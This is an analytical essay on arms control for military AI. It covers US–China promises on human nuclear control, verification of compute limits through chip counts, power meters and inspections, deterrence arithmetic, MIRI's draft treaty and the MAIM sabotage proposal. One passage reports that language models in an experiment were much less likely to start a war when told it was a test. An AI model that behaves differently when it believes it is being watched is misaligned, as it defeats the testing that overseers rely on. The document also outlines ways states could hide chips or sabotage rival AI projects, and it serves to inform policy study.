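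Military planners have little guidance on using AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain human, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He said China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries, which would make such reliance tempting.

### Declarations open to many countries

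The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons. States that endorse it agree to review AI weapons for legality, test them, train their users and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text does not.

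A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has addressed similar issues. The United States and China both endorsed the general call to action from the first summit, at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries accepted a more detailed text that included human control over nuclear weapons, but China declined. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed principles on human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command, and the United States and China both declined.

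China rejected the Seoul text only two months before Xi accepted the similar nuclear promise in Lima. A country that refuses to sign at a summit may therefore object to the forum, or to other parts of the document, but still accept one of its rules. A short bilateral text that China accepts is more useful for preventing war between major powers than a long one endorsed mainly by American allies. The large declarations may still help those allies, who would fight alongside the United States, adopt the same safeguards.

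### Marking, notifying and testing autonomous systems

In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, similar to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their ideas included marking such systems, keeping them out of certain areas and sharing information about how to test them.

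Uncrewed craft have already caused one dispute between the United States and China. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, within sight of the ship that operated it, and returned it five days later. Seizing a boat with sailors aboard would have been far more serious. With a more autonomous craft, each side might also have to guess whether someone had ordered its movements.

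Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat turns toward a destroyer. If a light or radio signal shows that software is steering the boat, the destroyer's captain can consider a navigation fault before opening fire. But a government could use the same signal to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. To remove that excuse, the agreement would have to make each state responsible for whatever its craft did, even if no one ordered it.

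Governments could also give a few days' notice of exercises with large groups of autonomous craft, as the American and Soviet navies did for dangerous activities after 1972. A rival could use ships and satellites to check many of these notices, but not to check whether the software had passed its tests. Even shared tests might mislead, since language models in Chupilkin's experiment were much less likely to start a war when told in the prompt that it was a test.

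In 2023, Sarah Shoker and colleagues published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Their proposals included crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, documents describing each model's abilities and limits, joint exercises, and marks that identify AI-generated images and video. Such marks could help an official judge whether a video of a rival leader ordering an attack is real, although a forger would leave them off. Many of these measures depend on companies as much as on armies, which suits AI because, as Fujimoto and Benz point out, private firms lead its development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons.

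The rules differ most in whether a rival could see someone breaking them.

| Rule | Could a rival see a breach? | Route to war it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Usually at once | Accidental clash or rapid escalation |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Probably not before a launch, and perhaps not afterward | Rapid escalation to nuclear war |
| Understanding reported from Shenzhen, 2026 | Rarely, and the two sides have not defined a "major" operation | Rapid escalation |
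| Political Declaration and REAIM texts | Rarely, because testing and training take place inside armed forces | Rapid escalation caused by faulty systems |
| Proposed marks and advance notices | Often, with ships, radar or satellites | A machine's mistake taken for an attack |

None of these rules does much to reduce the risk of preventive war, because a state that feared falling permanently behind its rival would fear it just as much if the rival marked every drone and kept a human in charge of each launch.

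### Whether an unverifiable promise is worth having

No foreign government can see whether a person or a program controls another country's nuclear weapons. Inspectors could not tell by counting missiles, and the country could change the software after they left. A further objection, suggested by Mearsheimer's argument, is that governments promise only what they already intended to do, so their promises don't change what they do.

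That may well be true of nuclear launches, but it also makes the promise easier to believe. Leaders have little desire to let a machine start a nuclear war without them, so they would gain little by cheating. Each side may still fear that the other has automated its forces, and a public statement offers some reassurance. In missile defense and drone combat, a few seconds can decide who survives, so the temptation to remove the human is much stronger. A promise without verification would probably not last long there.

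Promises can also change how armed forces work. A general ordered to keep a human in control must decide who that person is, what evidence they will see, how long they will have to decide and what to do if communications fail. Officers then train for those procedures, and contractors design equipment around them. A government that later wanted to break its promise would have to rewrite manuals and retrain crews, and somebody might object or leak the change.

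The naval agreement worked partly through orders of this kind, but sailors could also see a breach and report it, which gave the other navy something specific to answer at the next review. Other countries can't see breaches of current AI promises in the same way, so each military has to police itself.

American and Chinese officers could make the promise easier to judge by telling each other how they would check an alarm from an AI system, or by working through an invented false alarm together. They would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, such as exact response times. An officer who had taken part in the exercise would know what questions to ask in a real crisis, and might recognize an answer that made no sense.

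Naval officers ran the reviews under the 1972 agreement, and McKinney reports that Winkler considers this direct contact essential to the agreement's survival. The current US–China dialogue on AI is led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier who also negotiate trade. Military officers would have to carry out any promise of human control, so they should help decide which operations count as major and who must approve them. The two militaries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai in November 2026, and they could reasonably use those talks to start with uncrewed ships and aircraft.

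## Checking compliance with limits on AI

A state that fears falling permanently behind its rival would want the rival to accept a limit on AI development, and would want early warning if the rival broke it. Verification eases the commitment problem by revealing violations before a cheater gains a decisive lead.

In the earlier example of preventive war, state A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today, and peace remains possible if its later chance is at least 0.6. Suppose state B accepts a limit on AI but starts a secret project that lowers A's chance by 0.05 a month. A's chance would fall to 0.6 in four months. If inspectors find the project within one month and A needs two more months to restart its own work, A can respond in time and has no reason to attack. If inspectors need three months, A will be too late. A government that expects this may refuse the limit, or attack before B can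 start.

The prospect of detection can also stop B from cheating at all. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that decides in each period whether to arm in secret. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out their discount for later payoffs, the state has no reason to cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

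Here *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from arming successfully instead of being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Let *S* be 2, *G* be 6 and *k* be 0.1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the deal holds as long as inspectors detect at least 17 percent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 30 percent, they must detect 79 percent. Above 35 percent, even detecting every failed attempt is not enough, because too many attempts succeed before anyone can react. These values are invented, but they illustrate why rapid progress in AI makes verification harder. Frequent checks help because a cheater can achieve less between them.

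### What each method can show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a declared model came from the training its owner describes, and that it has the properties the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a test of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. They must also account for all the computing in known data centers and rule out hidden ones. The paper covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whether a particular technical rule would make anyone safer is a separate problem.

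Counting AI chips is a natural first step in checking compliance, because few companies can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry and a record of each chip's movements.

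Such records would not show what the chips were being used for, and they would miss many that changed hands before the counting began. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought into China between 100,000 and one million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

Inspectors inside a large data center can recognize it immediately from its server racks and cooling equipment. Larger data centers are also easier to locate. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips. They are unsure whether agencies would find sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

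Electricity use helps inspectors find AI chips. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, and 100,000 need 70 megawatts. The power lines that supply the largest sites are visible in satellite images. A government could hide chips in an old aluminum smelter, where large power lines would not look suspicious, so inspectors would have to visit smelters too.

Power meters inside a known data center can help inspectors check what its chips are doing. The operator declares its computing jobs, and inspectors rerun a sample of them on a computer that both sides trust. They then estimate how much power all the declared jobs should have used and compare that with the meter reading. A much higher reading suggests undeclared jobs. An operator might account for the extra power by declaring wasteful programs, so inspectors need a reliable way to recognize them.

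Devices on the cables between chips could provide another check by recording the data that pass through. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore install slow cables that let a site run existing models but make training new ones impractical.

AI chips could also be designed to start only with approved software and log their own work, which could leave the fewest ways to cheat. But the manufacturer may be in a rival country, and the buyer must trust that nobody built in a secret flaw.

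Other methods depend on people, such as interviewing AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for interviewers to keep track of many of them. Conflicting accounts may expose a secret project, but a government can staff the project with loyal people and coach them. Intelligence agencies can look for what countries haven't declared, but a government often cannot show other countries the evidence without revealing how it got it.

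| Method | Readiness in 2025 | Work still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Sales records existed, but no international registry | Trace past sales and smuggled chips |
| Data-center visits | Inspectors could start with familiar methods | Agree on access, especially to military sites |
| Power meters and network devices | Early research | Build tamper-proof equipment and small computing centers that both sides trust |
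| On-chip records | Some chips had related security features, but states could probably defeat them | Check finished chips against their designs and replace or adapt insecure ones |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable with little preparation | Protect informants from their own governments |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Share evidence without exposing sources |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to provide meaningful evidence of compliance. In July 2025, they expected determined states to get around the hardware methods until researchers made substantial progress. Scher and colleagues, using a 2024 estimate, say secure on-chip methods would take two to five years to develop. An agreement signed before the hardware methods are ready would depend mostly on site visits, information from insiders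 and spying.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Inspectors may not be able to check every site. If 2 of 100 declared sites are in violation and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have a 36 percent chance of visiting at least one of them, because the probability of missing both is (80 ÷ 100) × (79 ÷ 99), or 64 percent. The chance rises to 75 percent with 50 visits, and reaching 95 percent takes 78 visits.

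A 36 percent risk of exposure might deter a government that would lose a great deal if caught, but it would do little to reassure a rival that fears falling decisively behind. If inspectors chose a new random set of 20 sites every year, their chance of finding a violator would reach 89 percent after five years, but the discovery could come years too late. These figures hold only if every visit to a violating site exposes the violation, and they leave out undeclared sites. Tips and intelligence are valuable because they let inspectors choose sites better than they could at random.

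Automated monitoring can cover every site, but it produces false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 sites break the rules, a test that catches 95 percent of violations will flag 19 of them. If the test also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 980 compliant sites, it will produce 49 false alarms. Only 28 percent of the 68 alarms would then be correct.

A second, equally accurate test of the 68 flagged sites would flag about 18 of the violators again but only two or three of the innocent sites. About 88 percent of the sites flagged twice would be violators. This is a strong argument for using several methods, but only if they make different mistakes. An unusual but legal program might cause false alarms on both a power meter and a network device. Even if the methods do make different mistakes, two governments could disagree about what a finding proved, so they would need a way to settle the dispute.

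### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty is the most detailed public design for a verified limit on AI. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, by which they mean AI much better than people at all mental tasks. Their definition is far narrower than the US government's use of "super intelligence."

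The draft bans new training that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to list these chips and move them there. They must then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

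Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s, by the tenth day at those with more than 1,000, and by the hundredth at those with more than 100. Finding the smallest groups of chips could take two years. They chose the limit of 16 H100s with this delay in mind, because 16 would need about two years to reach the banned level of training.

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could reach that level in just over a day. Under the draft, a state has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the treaty's council approves a surprise visit, so they might arrive just as training ended. Training one such model would not by itself give the cheater a decisive lead, since at least 50 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. A project a hundred times larger would take the same site almost four months, leaving much more time to intervene.

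Getting the council's approval may be the harder part. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could block a surprise inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A country using its veto would be following the rules, so it would not help to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest an agreement could do.

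Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, about 370 chips could do the work of 10,000. Inspectors might well miss a site that small, though they could probably find one with 10,000 chips. To prevent this, the draft would ban research that makes training more efficient. But this ban is much harder to check than a limit on large data centers, because a small group working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers.

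Existing models could keep running. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could contribute much to building superintelligence. As models do more AI research, inspectors will also have to monitor what the models are working on, and Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be.

They accept that the political will for such a treaty did not exist in 2025 and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Many governments that want to avoid war do not share MIRI's view of extinction risk, but they could still use parts of the design, such as chip registers and advance notice of large training projects, in a much less restrictive agreement.

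### Why states refuse inspection

Arms control is rare, even though a state could prove it isn't cheating by letting its rival look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse this access because the inspectors would learn too much. Inspectors who confirm that a military base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If inspectors must detect 79 percent of cheating, but detecting more than 50 percent requires access that would help them plan an attack, no inspection can satisfy both sides.

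Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off between transparency and security in three rivalries that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had given up its banned weapons for good, which contributed to the 2003 war.

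Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own military weaknesses. The great powers had more success limiting large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The two countries accepted inspections only in the rare cases when they thought the risk to their secrets was fairly small.

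Some governments may have raised these objections about spying as an excuse to build more weapons. But that would not explain why agreements so often covered weapons that rivals could count from a distance. This pattern suggests that limits on the number and size of large data centers would be easier to negotiate than limits on what happens inside them.

AI worsens the trade-off between inspection and secrecy in at least one way. Unlike an inspector who looks at a missile, one who copies a trained model's files leaves with the model itself. A single data center may also serve hospitals, banks and an air force. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the wider dilemma for states, which may want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

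Engineers hope to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. In one proposal by Baker and colleagues, both countries would examine a monitoring device before it was installed. Its records would go to a small computing center that both had physically secured, where software would compare them with the operator's declaration. Ideally, inspectors would learn only whether the two matched. MIRI's draft also bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of a training site. It allows limits on inspectors' physical access to sensitive sites, which would give a government that wanted to cheat good reason to do it there.

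Better privacy technology would not hide where the data centers are. The draft requires governments to register their locations and gather chips in fewer places. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage because others could disable the chips more easily if a country broke the agreement. By Coe and Vaynman's logic, a country that fears attack would see it as a reason not to sign. The draft also permits remote off switches for chips, which would make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a tool.

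### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, the agency mainly checked the material that countries declared. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere in the complex and at undeclared sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to use declared reactor fuel for a bomb, taking it between inspections, which took place about every six months. The agency discovered the size of the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to give inspectors much greater access.

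The inspectors had counted the declared material correctly, but the main program was hidden. A treaty that checked only declared data centers could fail in the same way.

The IAEA then began testing dust for traces of secret nuclear work and used more intelligence from governments. These methods soon helped in North Korea, where laboratory tests and American satellite images suggested the government had not declared all its plutonium. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world had thirteen years' warning of that test, so detection was not the main failure. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, complains that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations.

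In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview operators. As of June 2025, 144 states allowed such inspections, according to Scher and colleagues. The agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has tampered with equipment or material.

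In March 2003, IAEA inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The United States invaded later that month, and searches after the invasion showed that the inspectors had been right. Accurate verification cannot prevent a war if a government does not believe the findings or has other reasons to fight.

Some critics of the NPT feared that it would make American leaders think they had solved the problem of nuclear proliferation and pay less attention to it. But according to Defense One (2015), US intelligence is now far better at tracking proliferation, and more focused on it, than when the treaty began. This shows that a treaty need not lead to complacency, though the United States had plenty of reasons to invest in intelligence even without the treaty.

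#### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty work?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. This record is impressive, but many members may never have wanted a bomb.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu dealt with this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member. Over ten years at those rates, the chance would be about 50 percent for a non-member and 11 percent for a member.

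Governments that secretly want nuclear weapons try to look like governments that do not, so statistical matching can pair two countries with very different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Still, few countries have ever had nuclear weapons programs, and nobody knows exactly when some of them began. Of 13 earlier, similar studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

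Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is the best available evidence that a treaty with inspections can restrain its members. It does not isolate the effect of inspections, because members also get help with civilian nuclear technology and risk sanctions if they cheat. The estimate also concerns countries without nuclear weapons. The NPT lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep theirs, so its success is weak evidence about whether the United States and China would accept limits on their own AI.

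### Is nuclear inspection a fair model for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections to the analogy. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose. Software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and experts disagree about the dangers. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably.

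Hatz replies that comparing even very different technologies can be useful, because it may show what will not work. Iraq is a good example. Scher and colleagues also admit that past treaties show only that governments can accept such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

The comparison is strongest for hardware. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are difficult to make, come from a few factories and are necessary for the largest projects. But having weapons-grade uranium is good evidence of what a country could build, while the same chips can run a translation service or train a military system. Someone can also send a trained model's files over an ordinary network, and counting chips would not reveal where they went.

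Treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide to what two major powers might accept. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile factory for up to thirteen years. They could weigh large vehicles as they left, and sometimes x-ray them, but could not enter the factory. Inspectors outside a data center could similarly measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic without learning most of its secrets. They would probably detect a large undeclared expansion, but they could not reliably distinguish permitted work from banned training.

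The two sides must also keep agreeing to be inspected. The New START nuclear treaty expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. According to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*, President Trump declined Vladimir Putin's proposal to keep observing the treaty's main limits for another year and said he would seek a new agreement that included China.

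Better technology cannot create this willingness. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to a deal before it makes sense to discuss how to enforce one. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Governments that tested monitoring equipment now would be better able to use such an opening, because they would be less likely to spend it arguing over whether the equipment worked.

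## Deterring attacks and broken agreements

Catching a violator changes a government's behavior only if the government expects the discovery to cost it something. A government that weighs gains against losses will keep an agreement if

*G* < *d* × *i* × *p* × *L*

Here *G* is what a state would gain by breaking the agreement, and *L* is what it would lose if penalized. *d* is the probability that somebody detects the violation, *i* is the probability that investigators then identify who is responsible, and *p* is the probability that other states then carry out the penalty. The same condition applies to attacks. A missile strike is easy to detect and trace, so *d* and *i* are close to 1. They can be much lower for a cyberattack, because the victim may not notice it for months and may never prove who was behind it.

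Suppose the chances of detection, identification and punishment are 0.75, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.18, so the penalty must be more than about 5.6 times the gain to deter a violation. For a government that hoped to gain $10 billion, that is about $56 billion. Perfect detection would lower the multiple only to 4.2, and perfect identification as well would lower it to 3.3. If detection and identification did not improve but the chance of punishment rose to 0.9, the multiple would fall to 1.9, or about $19 billion.

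Political will matters more than detection here. Perfect detection, up from a 0.75 chance, could raise the overall chance of punishment by at most a third, while certain political will, up from a 0.3 chance, could more than triple it. Better investigators would help more where governments are eager to punish attacks but cannot trace them.

Threatening a harsher penalty does little to make up for a weak will to impose it, since harsh penalties usually hurt the states that impose them. If a violation has a 60 percent chance of being detected and traced to the violator, the expected penalty is 6 when other states have a 10 percent chance of imposing a penalty of 100, and about 16 when they have a 90 percent chance of imposing a penalty of 30.

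Deterrence also requires a state to expect better treatment if it complies than if it cheats. At the higher level of will, a violator faces a 54 percent chance of punishment (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9). If other states also had a 20 percent chance of punishing an innocent government by mistake, cheating would raise the risk of punishment by only 34 percentage points. The penalty needed to deter cheating would then be 2.9 times the gain from it, instead of 1.9 times.

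### What a body adds to national threats

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a state that wants to deter some AI activity needs a red line that it can monitor and that its rivals know about. It also needs the ability and the will to carry out its threat. The United States and China could each meet these conditions without an international institution, but one might make their threats clearer and more believable.

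If a treaty publishes the limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, no government can plausibly claim that it didn't know about it. A published limit also makes it harder for whoever punishes violations to invent an offense afterward.

Shared attribution means experts from several countries examine the evidence together, so other governments don't have to trust the accuser. This raises *i* but not necessarily *p*. After a South Korean warship sank in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, investigators from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it. China, North Korea's main partner, did not accept their conclusion. The Security Council condemned the attack that July without saying who had carried it out.

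Penalties agreed in advance more directly address governments' reluctance to punish violators. A government that cuts off trade with a violator loses business, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. If all of them have promised the same penalty, a government that holds back breaks its promise. The promise is weaker when the violator is the largest customer of half the members.

### Trade barriers, sanctions and the MIRI draft

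Trager and colleagues' plan, jurisdictional certification, penalizes a whole country instead of a company. If the proposed International AI Organization found a country's oversight inadequate, other members would refuse imports that relied on AI from that country and could stop selling it specialized chips. Customs officers could apply these rules every day, which makes punishment more likely than under a system that needs a new political decision for each violation.

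The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, uses similar pressure. Banks treat countries on its lists as risky, and many governments have changed their laws to get off them. But when it suspended Russia's membership in 2023, it did not add Russia to its blacklist, which already included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

Certification is also designed for civilian AI. It could punish a country that let its companies behave recklessly, but a country could continue a secret military project while its civilian regulator was rated highly. Trade barriers also take years to work, which is too slow to stop a project that might succeed in months.

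The UN Security Council has much stronger powers, since it can order every UN member to stop trading with a country and can authorize force. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council banned nearly all trade with it. Iraq lost most of its oil income but stayed until an American-led coalition drove it out. Libya gave way without a war, handing over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Scotland, but only after seven years of sanctions. The Council cannot impose anything on the United States, China or Russia, because each has a veto.

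As Scher and colleagues describe the MIRI draft, enforcement starts with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt or slow the project. Other penalties would take effect earlier. States outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Each member would have to punish its own researchers for forbidden work. The council could cap world chip production so that a country quitting the agreement would not have a stockpile ready.

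The harshest version of this idea predates the draft. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025).

Scher and colleagues aim these measures mainly at states that stay outside the agreement. They reason that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years, so both would want to hold others back. That shared interest makes it credible that they would jointly punish a smaller country. They could not credibly threaten each other with the same penalties, because the council decides by consensus and either could block a penalty against itself. The only penalty left would be for the other to abandon the agreement and resume its own work.

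| Penalty | Who decides | Likely effect on a smaller state | Likely effect on the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of certification | An expert body, with customs officers applying the result | Strong over several years | Weak, because the punishers would lose a huge market |
| Security Council sanctions | Fifteen states, five with a veto | Severe, but often slow to change policy | None |
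| MIRI draft | A council that starts with two members | Strong if both members agree | The other member can leave the deal |
| Sabotage by a rival | The rival alone | Strong, with little risk of retaliation | Uncertain, with a risk of war |

#### Collective punishment of weak and strong states

The League of Nations, which preceded the UN, shows the difference well because it dealt with both kinds of violator. In October 1925, Greek troops invaded Bulgaria after a shooting at the border. Britain, France and Italy agreed that the troops should leave, the League's council told them to, and they left within days. Greece later paid compensation.

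Ten years later Italy invaded Ethiopia. The League declared Italy the aggressor and imposed sanctions but left out oil, which the Italian army needed. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. British and French leaders feared a war with Italy and hoped for its help against Germany. Italy conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

In both cases, nobody had trouble detecting the invasion or identifying the invader. The cases differed in the deterrence condition's *p* and *L*. The major powers could coerce Greece with almost no effort or risk, whereas a penalty large enough to stop Italy might have started the war they wanted to avoid.

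Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test of sanctions. Western governments had threatened severe sanctions beforehand, but the threat did not prevent the invasion. They then imposed the sanctions, freezing about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Russia's economy shrank slightly that year and grew the next, partly because China and India bought its oil. The sanctions may have weakened the Russian army over time, but the war went on.

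China can also retaliate. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent. China responded with tariffs of 125 percent and limits on exports of rare-earth metals, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. In May both governments cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. This suggests that a major power's customers might not keep up a punishment for long if it hurts them too, although this was a trade dispute between two countries rather than a collective penalty.

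An international body could reliably impose only modest penalties on the United States or China for breaking an agreement on AI, but the gain from cheating could be enormous if it brought lasting military superiority. A state that won such superiority might not have to fear punishment.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to fill this gap with a threat to stop the project before it succeeds. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of artificial superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of the system would also endanger its rivals. They conclude that rivals would have reason to sabotage the project first, and that a government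 that expected this would not make a bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney lists threats ranging from mild to catastrophic: cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to cables and power supplies, assassination of researchers, missile strikes on data centers, and nuclear strikes. He expects China to be much less willing to carry out the later ones.

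*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that sabotaging AI projects is feasible at present because the largest data centers are too big and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and attackers could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years. One precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

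#### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike becomes as attractive as waiting:

*V* = [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ *π*

*V* is the value of the prize, *I* the upfront cost of the attempt, *π* the chance that the strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not. If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a prize worth about 12 is enough to tempt an attacker whose strike has a 90 percent chance of success, but the prize must be worth 910 if that chance is 10 percent. Hiding missiles well therefore helps deter an attack, because it lowers the chance that a strike would destroy them all.

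In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the loser can no longer retaliate, so this protection disappears. That result follows from assuming that the winner would dominate completely. Fearon doubts this because he expects nuclear forces to survive.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, where the attack comes before the weapon exists. The comparison also shows a weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025. Neither did Iraq or Syria when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. In the early 1960s the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites and decided against it. Ukrainian drones did hit nuclear-capable bombers at Russian air bases in June 2025, but Ukraine was already fighting off a Russian invasion.

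#### Whether sabotage would cost enough

Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that a government that halts its AI program for fear of an attack loses about as much as it would in the attack, so it might as well continue and hope that no attack comes.

Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If rivals had an 80 percent chance of stopping it, the project would still be worth 20 on average, twice its cost. The threat of sabotage would deter the project only if attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. If each successful attack also destroyed other computing worth 50, a success rate above 60 percent would be enough. But the more an attack destroys beyond the project itself, the more it resembles the opening of a war. Supporters of MAIM want AI data centers in remote places to reduce casualties, but that would also make an attack less of a deterrent.

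Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that continues its project. The government would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Both effects are plausible, but they fall far short of preventing the project.

#### Seeing the danger in time

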